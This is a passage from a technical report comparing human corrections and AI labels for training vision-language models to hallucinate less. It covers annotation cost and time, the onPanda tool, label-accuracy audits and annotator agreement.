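Both reward models may have learned to recognize edited text rather than accurate text. They did much worse than guessing on POVID, where they usually rated the answer with the added errors higher. The edited answer is the better one in HA-DPO and RLHF-V but the worse one in POVID. The reward model trained on POVID showed the reverse pattern, scoring about 30% on both sets of corrections. A bias toward longer or shorter answers might also explain some of these results.

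The AI-ranked samples have their own problem. The reward model trained on them couldn't tell a human-corrected answer from the original (49.5%), so it had not learned to recognize accurate descriptions in general either. It did do better on average on the other datasets, at 64% compared with 55% for the one trained on human corrections. (Both averages include two datasets that the table leaves out.)

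Training on human corrections cut LLaVA 1.5's hallucination rate from 54.5% to 28.5%, so the findings above don't mean that such corrections teach a student only superficial habits.

Ye and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5-7B as a student on several of these datasets, but not on RLHF-V. The share of descriptions with an invented object was 47.8% before training, 49.3% with HA-DPO and 8.5% with RLAIF-V. Both datasets use AI feedback, yet the gap between them is more than twice as large as the gap between human corrections and AI pairs in the RLAIF-V study. Dataset size may explain part of the difference, since RLAIF-V has over 80,000 examples and HA-DPO about 6,000.

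### Reference answers as text to learn or as an answer key

In *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment much like the one with hybrid pairs. They took 4,200 prompts from RLHF-V and 3,400 from VLFeedback, along with each prompt's reference answer. The RLHF-V answers are presumably the human-corrected ones, while models wrote the VLFeedback answers.

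Training had two rounds. In the first, the better answer in each pair was the reference answer and the worse one was a hallucinated answer by LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the second, the student wrote five answers to each prompt, and a classifier built from Qwen2-VL-7B estimated the probability that each contained a hallucination. The answer with the lowest probability became the better one and the answer with the highest the worse one. The researchers dropped prompts if all five answers seemed hallucinated or all five seemed free of hallucinations.

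They then repeated the second round with one change, putting the reference answers back in place of the student's own better answers. In another version, they kept the student's answers but didn't drop any prompts. All the runs in this table used ordinary DPO.

| Training | Object HalBench, responses (%) | Object HalBench, mentions (%) | MMHal-Bench, hallucination rate (%) | MMHal-Bench, score (0–6) |
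|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 16.0 | 61 | 2.01 |
| First round only | 48.7 | 14.6 | 50 | 2.53 |
| Second round, student's own clean answers | 13.7 | 3.5 | 34 | 2.86 |
| Second round, reference answers | 24.3 | 7.2 | 48 | 2.40 |
| Second round, no prompts dropped | 19.0 | 4.8 | 65 | 2.14 |

Replacing the student's answers with reference answers raised the hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 13.7% to 24.3%, close to the rise from 10.1% to 25.7% in the RLAIF-V study. The two experiments used different labelers and partly different prompts, so the result doesn't seem to be specific to one setup.

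In the more successful run, the classifier saw the reference answer when it judged each of the student's answers. Both runs therefore used the same reference text, which was much more useful as an answer key than as text for the student to learn. This suggests that human corrections could be used differently, to help a labeler check the student's own attempts.

Having the student write the preferred answers itself was not enough if those answers were wrong. When the researchers kept every prompt, the preferred answer was sometimes only the least bad of five hallucinated ones. The training set was almost twice as large, but the results were worse on both tests, and the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was higher than the untrained model's.

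### Imitating GPT-4V

A stronger model can write text for a student model to imitate, or it can correct the student's own text, and these two methods had opposite effects on hallucination. RLHF-V hallucinated more after Yu and colleagues fine-tuned it on GPT-4V's long descriptions.

Some of this increase is expected, since the model's answers were longer and mentioned 1.8 times as many objects. If a share $p$ of the responses contained a hallucination before, and the model then made 1.8 times as many statements with the same accuracy, the new share would be roughly $1-(1-p)^{1.8}$. The last row of the table gives this estimate.

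| Model | Objects (%) | Positions (%) | Numbers (%) | All types (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF-V | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 55.5 |
| After imitating GPT-4V | 45.2 | 10.3 | 20.6 | 75.3 |
| Estimate from length alone | 36 | 13 | 24 | 77 |

The estimate is crude, because it assumes that errors are independent and many MHumanEval questions need only short answers. Still, it accounts for the whole increase in the overall rate. Only invented objects increased more than estimated, which suggests that imitation made the model more likely to report things that aren't there, but not generally less accurate per statement.

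Yu and colleagues' explanation, that the student model learned to guess at details it couldn't see, draws on a talk by the AI researcher John Schulman. The student couldn't see these details because GPT-4V worked with images at 7.6 times the resolution. In the café photograph, GPT-4V might read a chalkboard menu that is only a gray smudge to the student. Fine-tuning the student to write "the menu lists two soups" would then teach it to mention soup when it describes pictures of cafés.

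A correction starts from the student model's own output. If the student describes a coat as red and GPT-4V changes this to green, the correction supplies the right answer for a detail the student had already tried to describe. It also identifies a mistake the student actually makes, whereas GPT-4V's own description is not based on the student's mistakes.

### Learning from GPT-4V's corrections

Yang and colleagues used GPT-4V as a corrector in their OPA-DPO experiments. They drew 4,800 examples from the RLAIF-V dataset and had LLaVA-1.5 answer the prompts. GPT-4V received the image, the prompt, LLaVA-1.5's answer and, as a reference, the preferred answer from RLAIF-V. It scored each sentence from 1 to 4 and corrected the faulty ones. The fine-tuning step before DPO used both the corrected and the reference answers.

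The researchers also trained students with only one of the two steps, fine-tuning or DPO. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Examples | AMBER hallucination (%) | AMBER Cover (%) | Object HalBench, responses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.7 |
| Fine-tuning only | 4,800 | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.0 |
| DPO only | 4,800 | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 4,800 | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.0 |
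| DPO only | 2,400 | 26.8 | 48.6 | 34.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 2,400 | 15.1 | 47.8 | 18.7 |

GPT-4V made the corrections in every run, so their accuracy can't explain why adding the fine-tuning step almost halved both hallucination rates. Training on 2,400 examples with the step also gave better results than training on 4,800 without it. These results support the off-policy argument, although the extra step also gives the student more training on the same text.

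Fine-tuning alone cut hallucination, and the student's descriptions covered slightly more of the image. Yet the RLHF-V model got worse after fine-tuning on GPT-4V's own descriptions. Both groups trained the student to reproduce text that GPT-4V had a hand in, so imitation isn't harmful in itself. The more likely reason for the difference is that the corrected answers stayed close to what the student could see. (The students were different too, and the RLHF-V model already hallucinated much less before it was fine-tuned.)

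Yang and colleagues' version of DPO has some other parts, which matter less for the overall hallucination rates:

- One part teaches the student to prefer its answer with the original image over the same answer with 30% of the pixels masked. Without it, AMBER hallucination was 15.4% instead of 11.6%, and the model got stuck repeating itself in 15.7% of descriptions instead of 0.6%.
- Another part keeps the better answers from becoming less likely during training. Without it, AMBER hallucination was 13.2%.
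- Some sentences count for more than others, depending on GPT-4V's scores and the type of error. Without these weights, the rate was 12.6%. Oddly, the published weights for accuracy are highest for sentences with no error, the opposite of dense DPO.

Yang and colleagues found that OPA-DPO performs much like RLHF-V without the fine-tuning step. At 13 billion parameters, 27.5% of this version's AMBER descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 25.1% for RLHF-V. OPA-DPO learned from 4,800 AI corrections and RLHF-V from 1,400 human ones, and other parts of their training differed too. The similar results therefore can't show that AI and human corrections are equally good, but they don't suggest a large advantage for either.

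In an example that Yang and colleagues publish, GPT-4V's feedback contains hallucinations even though it had a reference answer. The trained students also leave things out. The 7-billion-parameter model's coverage fell from 51.6% to 47.9%, and in one example, the trained 13-billion-parameter model describes a man sitting on concrete steps but omits the phone he is looking at.

### When other models' answers help

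Training on answers by other models does not always hurt the student. Ye and colleagues tested this with FeedQuill, in which several openly available models check the claims in each answer. The researchers use the resulting preference pairs to train reward models, then train the student with reinforcement learning.

One experiment compared pairs made from the student's own answers with pairs made from other LLaVA models' answers. The student, LLaVA-1.5-13B, first scored 2.33 out of 6 on MMHal-Bench. It reached 2.74 with its own answers, 2.53 with the other models' answers and 2.83 with both. On DeCapBench, which tests how accurate and complete detailed captions are, it rose from 25.6 to 26.3 with its own answers, 34.8 with the other models' answers and 37.7 with both.

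The other models' answers were somewhat less useful on the hallucination test but much better for detailed captions. The training method probably explains why they did no harm. Those answers were used only to train the reward models, and the student learned from answers it wrote itself. With DPO, the student has to learn directly from the other models' text.

A well-chosen set of outside answers can be useful even with DPO, as in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024), which used LLaVA 1.6-7B as the student throughout.

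Training the student offline on POVID's pairs improved it more than training it online on its own answers. This makes sense because POVID's pairs specifically target hallucination. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments had people and an AI labeler judge the same answers. Experiments on text-only models have come closer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compared ways of filtering a pool of unverified preference pairs to train a reward model. Human curation brought the largest improvement, 2.3 points over the starting model. *RLTHF* (2025) compared DPO training on human labels, AI labels and a mix of the two. Training on AI labels alone did significantly worse than training on a mix with a few well-chosen human labels. Human judgment therefore seems to add something when the text stays the same. It's unclear whether this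 carries over to images, where the labels depend on seeing details correctly.

For vision-language models, the fair test suggested earlier for RLHF-V would work best with fresh answers from the student. Human annotators and an AI labeler would each correct every answer under the same rules, changing as little as possible and adding no new details. Two copies of the student would then train, one on each set of corrections.

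To separate the source of feedback from its form, the annotators and the labeler could also choose between pairs of the student's answers. This would give four training sets: human corrections, AI corrections, human choices and AI choices. The RLAIF-V study compared only human corrections with AI choices, and its human annotators had corrected other models' answers.

People and models may word the same correction differently, and the student may already be more likely to produce one wording than the other. The researchers should therefore check how likely the student was, before training, to produce each set of corrections. The two sets could also be nearly identical. If the annotators and the labeler made the same edits to 90% of the answers, any difference between the trained models would come from the other 10%. Training only on the answers where they disagreed would make the difference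 easier to see.

The tests would also have to be larger than usual. If one student hallucinated in 20% of its responses and the other in 25%, an experiment would need about 1,100 responses from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With Object HalBench's 300 images, the gap would have to be about nine points for the same chance of detection. AMBER's 1,004 images are nearly enough to detect the five-point gap, but its score for descriptions covers only objects, so people would still have to check colors, positions and the text on signs.

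## Measurements of annotation time and cost

The cost of having people correct a model's answers depends mainly on how long the corrections take. *onPanda*, from the Chinese company StepFun, measures that time in a small timed study and in a log of more than 25,000 working sessions.

### Fixing the first wrong word

An annotator using the onPanda tool reads an answer up to the first wrong token, such as "red" in the café description. The tool shows the model's 20 most likely tokens at that point. The annotator clicks a suitable one ("green") or types a replacement. The tool then deletes everything after the correction, and the model regenerates the rest. The annotator reads on and repeats this until the answer is acceptable.

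The corrections are local and mostly in the model's own words. But the model rewrites everything after each correction, so the old and new answers can differ by more than the corrected word.

StepFun's researchers compared this method with two others, using answers from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. For rewriting, annotators edited the model's answer directly. For ranking, they put four answers in order and recorded whether the best was good enough to use as training text. Three annotators worked on 21 image-description prompts, divided into three groups of seven. Each annotator used a different method for each group, in rotated order, so every prompt went through all three methods but no annotator saw the same prompt twice.

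| Method | Median time (s) | Mean time (s) | Prompts with an acceptable answer | Preference pairs per prompt | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking four answers | 336 | 684 | 11 of 21 | 6.00 | −0.83% |
| Rewriting | 681 | 711 | 21 of 21 | 0.95 | +36.31% |
| Fixing the first wrong token | 330 | 516 | 21 of 21 | 7.43 | +0.86% |

The median annotation time with onPanda was about half that of rewriting, but the mean was only 27% lower. The mean matters more for a budget, because an employer also pays for the time spent on slow prompts. All 21 prompts took 3.0 hours with onPanda, 4.0 with ranking and 4.1 with rewriting.

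Ranking was as fast as onPanda on a typical prompt but much slower on hard ones, where annotators had to review four long answers. For 10 of the 21 prompts, none of the four answers was acceptable. Ranking therefore took about 22 minutes per acceptable answer, compared with 12 for rewriting and 9 for onPanda.

Some of onPanda's advantage over rewriting comes from how it handles repeated errors. If a description wrongly mentions a red coat three times, someone rewriting it has to find all three mentions. With onPanda, the annotator corrects the first mention and the model usually stays consistent with the correction.

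Perplexity measures how unlikely the model finds a text:

$$\text{PPL}(y)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid I,x,y_{<t})\Big)$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer $y$. The model's own fresh answers had a perplexity of 1.171, which corresponds to an average probability (a geometric mean) of 0.85 per token. The figure was 1.181 for onPanda's answers and 1.596 for the rewritten ones, or 0.85 and 0.63 per token. For a 200-token answer, the total log probability would be about −32 for the model's own text, −33 for onPanda's and −94 for rewritten text. By the off-policy argument, a model should find the rewritten answers much harder to learn from.

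The faster method, onPanda, did not produce worse answers. When GPT-5.5 compared the final answers in pairs, onPanda's answers won 66.7% of their comparisons, the rewritten answers won 54.8%, and the top-ranked answers won 28.6%. Human evaluators preferred onPanda's answer to the rewritten one in 54.8% of pairs, which is close to even given the small number of prompts.

The study's main limitation is that nobody trained a model on the resulting data, so it can't show whether the faster corrections reduce hallucination. It also used only one model and three of StepFun's own annotators, though none had developed the tool. Each method ran in different software, so the interfaces may explain some of the time differences. Annotators who rewrote answers had to make them good enough in every respect, which may take longer than correcting only the hallucinations, as annotators did for RLHF-V.

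### Why the average session took five times the median

StepFun also uses the tool in its regular work. *onPanda* reports that 32 annotators had completed 25,596 sessions on images in 3,557 hours. The mean time per session was 8.3 minutes, but the median was 1.65 minutes.

The median is low because 49.1% of the accepted answers needed no correction, so the annotator only had to read and approve them. The mean is high because some sessions took far longer. A quarter of the sessions took at most 0.64 minutes, half took at most 1.65, and three quarters took at most 4.48. Even at these upper limits, the fastest three quarters would contribute only 1.7 minutes to the 8.3-minute mean, so the slowest quarter must account for at least about 80% of the hours and average at least 27 minutes per session.

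This calculation assumes that the total hours and the session times measure the same thing, which is doubtful. In StepFun's log for AI agents that use tools, the total hours imply a mean of 25.0 minutes per session. The median is 31.3 minutes, and the lowest mean the quartiles allow is 24.8 minutes. Real data would rarely come so close to that limit, so the two sets of figures may come from different records.

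Annotators made an average of 2.3 corrections per image session, and three quarters of these were clicks on one of the model's own candidates. The total time averaged 3.7 minutes per correction, compared with a little over a minute in the timed study, where each answer needed about seven corrections. The tasks differed, but one likely reason for the difference is that annotators also have to read the correct text, and they read more of it per error when errors are rarer.

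### What human labels have cost

MM-RLHF employed more than 50 annotators for two months, and eight experts checked their work. Zhang and colleagues report that each long question about an image took over 8 minutes on average, including scoring and ranking several answers. The dataset has 9,575 such questions, so they took at least 1,280 hours, which would cost about $13,000 at $10 an hour. If 50 annotators worked full time for both months, the project would have taken about 16,000 hours and cost $160,000 at the same rate, excluding the experts' pay.

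Simpler tasks cost much less. Sun and colleagues spent $3,000 on the 10,000 comparisons for LLaVA-RLHF, or $0.30 each. Gunjal and colleagues give no spending figure for M-HalDetect, but their annotators first had to pass a training course with at least 85% accuracy, which adds to the cost.

Cui, Chai and colleagues (2026) gave human reviewers an even simpler task in *DreamRealm*. Their method edits an image to make a hallucinated answer true. If a model wrongly says that a coat is red, an image editor makes the coat red, and training teaches the model which answer goes with which picture. The reviewers only decide whether each edited picture supports its answer and, in a second round, whether any other answer to the same question also fits the picture.

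Hourly pay also varies. Annotators earned $7 an hour for *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for finding documents that contain images and text, and $18 an hour for *X-Stream* (2026), a benchmark for video understanding. Validation adds to the cost, and in *MRMR* it took 4 minutes per question on top of the 10 minutes for annotation.

### What AI labels have cost

Some text-only studies publish their AI labeling costs. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) labeled TikTok comments for hate speech. Its 5,000 human labels cost $416, or about 8 cents each. GPT-5.2 labeled 25,974 comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each.

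A more expensive model can remove the cost advantage of AI labeling over human labeling. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates that labeling one example costs at most $0.0025 with a model running on the researchers' own hardware, but about $0.36 with GPT-5.2 Pro. The researchers paid close to $0.36 for three crowdworkers to label an example.

Marking hallucinated spans is closer to the task this report covers. GPT-4o's span labels for the text-only dataset in *When Models Lie, We Learn* (2025) cost an estimated $535. Annotators for RAGTruth, the dataset's human-labeled counterpart, earned $25 an hour, and two of them labeled each response. At that rate, $535 would pay for about 21 hours of one annotator's work.

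For images, the RLAIF-V study reports computing time instead of prices. Yu and colleagues collected the data for their 7-billion-parameter model in 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs. This covered 16,000 instructions, an average of 1.44 GPU-minutes each. Data collection took 50 hours when the 12-billion-parameter model labeled its own answers, so not using a larger labeler saved no computing time.

### A worked comparison

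The following example compares the cost of 1,400 human corrections, the number in RLHF-V, with the cost of RLAIF-V's AI labels. It is only illustrative, because the times come from different tasks. The time per correction is the mean from onPanda's image log, which covers more than hallucinations. The wage is the $10 an hour that Yu and colleagues paid people to write detailed image descriptions for a benchmark. The price of $2 per GPU-hour is an assumption.

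| | Human corrections | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Time per example | 8.34 minutes | 1.44 GPU-minutes |
| Price | $10 per hour | $2 per GPU-hour |
| Cost per example | $1.39 | $0.05 |
| Number of examples | 1,400 | 16,000 |
| Total for labels | about $1,900 | about $770 |
| Training the student | less than $16 | about $96 |

A human example costs 29 times as much as an AI-labeled one, but the human dataset costs only two and a half times as much because it has far fewer examples. In the human column, an example is one corrected answer, while in the AI column it is one instruction, which yields at most two preference pairs and sometimes none.

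The totals depend heavily on the prices. The human corrections would cost about $1,400 at $7 an hour and about $4,900 at $25 an hour. Having a second person check them would add 40% if the check took as long relative to the main task as in *MRMR*. The AI labels would cost the same as the human corrections at about $5 per GPU-hour. If the AI labels instead cost $0.36 for each of the 16,000 instructions, the estimate for GPT-5.2 Pro on text, they would cost about $5,800 in total, three times as much as the human corrections.

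Neither total includes the researchers' own time. The human one also leaves out recruiting and training annotators.

### Cost per point of hallucination removed

A cheap label is a poor buy if it teaches the student little. Dividing the label costs above by the fall in the hallucination rate gives a rough cost per percentage point:

| | RLHF-V: fall (points) | RLHF-V: cost per point | RLAIF-V 7B: fall (points) | RLAIF-V 7B: cost per point |
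|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, responses | 38.3 | $50 | 44.0 | $17 |
| MHumanEval, all types | 19.2 | $100 | 22.6 | $34 |
| MHumanEval, corrections only | 9.6 | $200 | – | – |

The last row counts only the improvement that came with the corrections, not the part from fine-tuning on VQAv2. The human labels cost 29 times as much as the AI labels per example, but only three to six times as much per point. However, the two projects trained different student models, and the points may not have been equally hard to remove.

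The gap is far larger in the RLAIF-V study's experiment, which trained the same model on each kind of feedback separately. With the same prompts, human corrections lowered LLaVA 1.5's hallucination rate on Object HalBench by 26.0 points, and AI preference pairs lowered it by 44.4. If each human example costs 29 times as much as an AI one, each point of reduction costs about 50 times as much with human corrections. However, the human corrections were made to other models' answers, which puts human feedback at a disadvantage in this comparison.

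Human corrections can be better value than comparisons, even though each correction costs more than four times as much. In the RLHF-V study, Yu and colleagues got about the same hallucination rate from 200 corrections as from 2,200 of the LLaVA-RLHF comparisons. At the prices above, the corrections would cost about $280 and the comparisons $660. On MMHal-Bench, reinforcement learning with all $3,000 worth of comparisons didn't lower LLaVA-RLHF's hallucination rate, so its cost per point of reduction can't be calculated.

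Lowering the hallucination rate by one percentage point probably costs more on newer models, which have fewer errors to remove. For example, Nam and Jeong's method lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average hallucination rate by only 1.3 points. If its labels cost $770, as RLAIF-V's did, each point would cost about $590.

### What recurs when the student changes

To train a new student with AI labels, developers have to collect and label its answers, which costs about another $770 in the example, plus the cost of training. They can reuse the small model that splits answers into claims, which took Yu and colleagues only about 14 GPU-hours, or $27, to prepare.

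Human corrections of the new student's answers would cost another $1,900. The prompts, images, guidelines and annotators' skills carry over. Reusing the old corrections costs nothing but may help less. When Yu and colleagues applied RLHF-V's data and method to LLaVA, the number of hallucinations fell by only 13.8%. *onPanda* has the same limitation, since its corrections resemble the text of the model that wrote the answers, which is less of an advantage when the student is a different model.

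The student model also changes during training, so RLAIF-V collects new labels in four rounds, each costing about $190. Paying people to correct one answer for each of the 4,000 instructions in a round would cost about $5,600. AI tools that speed up correction could narrow this gap, but probably not close it.

Repeated human work is more affordable when the task is simple. Cui and colleagues look for hallucinations separately in each of the three models they train, so people have to review new edited images for each one. Looking once at each of the 43,483 pairs they kept would take about 87 hours in total. At $10 an hour, that is about $870, or $290 per model. Their second round of review and the images they rejected add to this cost.

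Human labels can also remain useful if developers use them to check answers instead of as training text for the student. The reward model from Gunjal and colleagues worked on other models' answers without new labels, and a corrected description can be used to check the answers of any later student.

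## Audits of how accurate the labels are

A model can improve even when many of its training labels are wrong, so its test results are weak evidence of how accurate the labels were. To audit the labels directly, researchers have people check a sample of AI labels, or have several people label the same answers and count how often they agree.

### People checking AI-labeled pairs

In the RLAIF-V study, Yu and colleagues had people check whether the labeler had preferred the right answer in each pair. The table shows how often they agreed with the labeler, along with the results of training LLaVA 1.5 on each kind of label.

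| Labels | Human agreement (%) | Object HalBench, responses (%) | AMBER accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, claim by claim | 96.7 | 20.6 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4V, whole answers (VLFeedback) | 92.3 | 37.9 | 72.8 |
| OmniLMM 12B, claim by claim | 90.0 | 33.0 | 75.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, whole answers | 66.7 | 53.1 | 73.5 |

Splitting answers into claims affected agreement more than the choice of labeler did. Judging claim by claim raised a 34-billion-parameter model's agreement from 66.7% to 96.7%, and a model about a third of its size reached 90.0% with the same method. Agreement also depended on how the verdicts were combined, and was only 83.3% when the score was the percentage of claims rejected instead of the number.

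A label counts as correct if the evaluator thinks the labeler's preferred answer is at least as good as the other one, so ties inflate these percentages. If evaluators consider a third of the pairs tied, a labeler that picks at random will be correct on that third and on half of the rest on average, or 66.7% overall. The whole-answer labels may have been no better than guessing, which would explain why training on them barely reduced hallucination.

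The sample was probably small. The four figures for the open models match 29, 27, 25 and 20 correct pairs out of 30, although a sample size of any multiple of 30 would also fit. With 30 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the best result would run from about 83% to 99%, which would distinguish it from 66.7% but not from 90.0% or 92.3%.

People agreed with GPT-4V's labels slightly more often than with OmniLMM's, but the student trained on GPT-4V's labels hallucinated more. This is probably because models other than the student wrote the answers in VLFeedback, the dataset GPT-4V labeled.

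Yu and colleagues also audited the AI judges that score models on benchmarks. An annotator agreed with 85 of 100 comparisons based on GPT-4's MMHal-Bench scores, and with 96 of 100 on RefoMB, a benchmark Yu and colleagues built. GPT-4 doesn't receive the image in either test, but for RefoMB it receives a human-checked description that averages 706 words, which gives it much more information. The annotator saw each decision before judging it, which may have raised both figures. *PVFH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for hallucinations caused by a question's premise, reports a stricter check in which people judged 200 answers without seeing the AI grades. Their judgments matched the grades 95.5% of the time.

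### Right about the pair, wrong about the claims

A labeler can choose the better answer while missing many of the errors in both. In the earlier example of the man slicing bread, the labeler correctly preferred answer A, but it caught only two of the three false claims and wrongly rejected a true one.

In a more extreme hypothetical case, a labeler misses half of all false claims, at random, and never rejects a true one. If it compares an answer with no errors to one with three, it will find at least one of the errors 87.5% of the time. Otherwise the scores tie and the pair is dropped. The better answer ranks first in every remaining pair, so an audit would find 100% agreement even though the labeler missed half of the errors. If the better answer has one error instead of none, about 92% of the remaining pairs are still in the right order.

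Pair agreement therefore doesn't show whether a preferred answer is free of hallucinations or how many hallucinations a dataset contains. To find out, people have to check individual claims or spans, and they often disagree about those.

### How often people agree

Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, measured this disagreement on a large scale. Their dataset, SHEEP, contains 20,000 answers to questions about images, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. The images and questions are harder than usual. Some questions have a false premise, and some images show unusual things such as a three-legged cat.

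The answers come from three sources:

- **Random:** 9,200 answers drawn at random from the output of five vision-language models.
- **Preselected:** another 9,200 from the same models, chosen with the help of a Gemma3 model that predicted which kind of hallucination each one contained. This was meant to collect more of the rare kinds.
- **Human-written:** 1,600 answers in which a person deliberately planted one kind of error. People wrote 400 of these, and the rest are translations that people checked and edited.

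Three annotators, mostly university students, marked the hallucinated spans in each answer and labeled each one as an invention, a mischaracterization, misread text, a miscount or "other". Their instructions were to mark as few characters as possible, to count claims nobody could verify from the image as hallucinations, and to leave expressions of uncertainty such as "it looks like" unmarked.

Mickus and colleagues measured agreement on whether an answer contains any hallucination with a version of Krippendorff's alpha. With two possible verdicts, it reduces to

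$$\alpha = 1-2d$$

where $d$ is the share of annotator pairs that disagree. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that half of the pairs disagree. The table converts alpha back into the share of pairs that agree. The last column gives the standard alpha for the type of error, on answers in which all the annotators found a hallucination.

| Sample | Any hallucination (α) | Annotator pairs that agree (%) | Type of error (α) |
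|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.41 | 71 | 0.43 |
| Preselected | 0.46 | 73 | 0.50 |
| Human-written | 0.57 | 79 | 0.63 |

For ordinary model output, two trained annotators who followed the same guidelines disagreed on whether an answer contained any error in almost three cases out of ten. Agreement also varied by model and language. Across the random and preselected samples, alpha was 0.50 for Gemma3's answers and 0.30 for Qwen3-VL's, and it was 0.50 for answers in Chinese and 0.32 for those in French.

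The human-written answers probably make the task look easier than it is. Their writers had to plant errors that an annotator could find from the image alone, while a real model's errors can be borderline. Even so, annotators sometimes marked nothing in an answer with a planted error. Some of these misses may be oversights, and others may be disagreements about what counts as a hallucination.

Annotators agreed even less on the exact words. For the preselected sample, the average overlap between two annotators' marks was 0.42, where overlap is the number of characters that both marked divided by the number that either marked. If one person marks "red" and another marks "red coat", the overlap is 3/8, or 0.38. An average of 0.42 could therefore mean that annotators noticed the same errors but drew the boundaries differently, or that they noticed different errors. When the type of error also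 had to match, the overlap fell to 0.31.

Mickus and colleagues publish an example that shows how this happens. A model was asked what a black sheep was doing and answered that it was grazing, with its head lowered toward the grass. All three annotators judged this to be invented, but one marked four phrases, another marked two longer passages, and the third marked the whole answer.

AI labels did poorly when Mickus and colleagues compared them with annotators' labels. Gemma3 had to label each answer with one of five types of error or "none", and its label counted as right if at least one of the three annotators had chosen the same one. It was right on 66% of the human-written answers and on 46% to 57% of the models' answers, depending on which model wrote them. This task is much harder than choosing the better of two answers, so the same labeler could do poorly here and still order most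 pairs correctly.

### Where the first error is

Annotators who use the onPanda tool correct an answer at its first unacceptable token, so both the position and the replacement can be compared across annotators. In *onPanda*, StepFun's researchers collected four independent annotations of the same answer for each of 21 image-description prompts. Pairs of annotators chose exactly the same position 30.95% of the time and were within four tokens of each other 44.44% of the time, compared with about 0.2% and 1.8% for positions picked at random.

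When two annotators corrected the same token, they chose the same replacement 69.44% of the time. Multiplying this by how often they corrected the same token suggests that only about one pair in five made an identical correction.

Agreement on the first error can be low even when annotators agree about the later ones. If one annotator objects to the second sentence of a description and another accepts it, their first corrections will differ. There can also be more than one good place to fix the same mistake. An annotator could correct "three bicycles" by changing the number, or by changing an earlier word and letting the model rewrite the sentence.

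### Models attempting the same task

Panda-CVL, a dataset and benchmark released with the tool, tests how well models can do this job. It has 7,491 annotation sessions, mostly in Chinese, and 652 of them form the test set. Each test session ends with an answer the annotator accepted, and many also contain earlier versions the annotator corrected. The test set therefore has 652 acceptable answers and 1,474 unacceptable ones.

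Each model receives the prompt and one answer, and must either accept the answer or identify the first wrong piece of text and give a replacement. The table shows four of the models tested. "Corrected" means that the model's position and replacement both matched the annotator's.

| Model | Acceptable answers accepted (%) | First errors located (%) | First errors corrected (%) | Corrected, out of those located (%) |
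|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 17.38 | 24.46 | 15.83 | 65 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-pro | 9.66 | 21.64 | 13.70 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.56 | 19.95 | 13.09 | 66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 53.37 | 15.26 | 10.18 | 67 |

GPT-6 located the most errors but accepted only about one in six of the answers the annotators had accepted. GPT-5.5 accepted the largest share of those answers but still tried to change nearly half of them. Using either model to correct answers without supervision would produce many edits that no annotator had asked for.

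The other scores are low, but so is agreement between annotators. Scored against one another in the same way, the annotators in the 21-prompt study would have located about 31% of first errors and made the same correction for roughly 21%. GPT-6 was not far behind, at 24% and 16%. When a model found the annotator's position, it chose the annotator's replacement about as often as another person did (65% against 69%). Most of the disagreement is about where the first error is.

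This comparison is only rough. The answers came from different models, and the 21 prompts all asked for image descriptions, while Panda-CVL also includes visual reasoning and other tasks. Each test answer has a single reference correction, so a model gets no credit for fixing a different error or fixing the same one in another reasonable way. Any change to an accepted answer also counts as a mistake, even if the model found something the annotator missed.

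Annotators could also reject an answer for being unclear or unhelpful, because they were deciding whether it was good enough to use as training text. Panda-CVL's scores therefore don't measure how many hallucinations a model can find. They suggest that current models can't yet reproduce one particular annotator's corrections, but also that a second annotator often couldn't either.

### Errors in human labels

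Agreement between people doesn't guarantee that they are right. Several researchers have gone back to human-labeled images and checked them again.

*RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) rechecked the labels behind POPE, a common hallucination test that asks whether a given object is in an image. POPE takes its answers from COCO's human labels for 500 photographs. Its questions about absent objects come in three versions: random objects, objects common in the dataset ("popular"), and objects that often appear with those in the picture ("adversarial"). Two people looked at every photograph again and agreed on new labels.

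| Original COCO label | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Ambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 76.9 | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| Absent, random | 98.4 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Absent, popular | 93.0 | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| Absent, adversarial | 90.5 | 2.2 | 7.3 |

Most of the false "present" labels came from confusing similar things, such as a scooter with a motorcycle or parsley with broccoli. The false "absent" labels came from objects that are hard to see, such as people in the background or a sliver of carrot in coleslaw. COCO's annotators had been inconsistent about ambiguous cases, such as whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

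After the corrections, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of 17 models on average F1 score, and Ovis2-4B rose from third to first. InternVL2.5-26B answered "yes" more often, so it had gained more from labels that wrongly marked objects as present. On the version with random objects, the number of false "yes" answers almost doubled for most models, because the original labels had counted many of them as correct.

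False "absent" labels are the bigger problem for measuring hallucination in descriptions, because Object HalBench counts an object as invented if COCO doesn't list it. Even a small error rate can distort the results. Suppose that 22 of 1,000 plausible objects missing from COCO's labels are actually present, as in the adversarial version. If a model mentions 15 of those 22 and invents 15 others, half of its apparent hallucinations are correct statements. This share grows as models improve.

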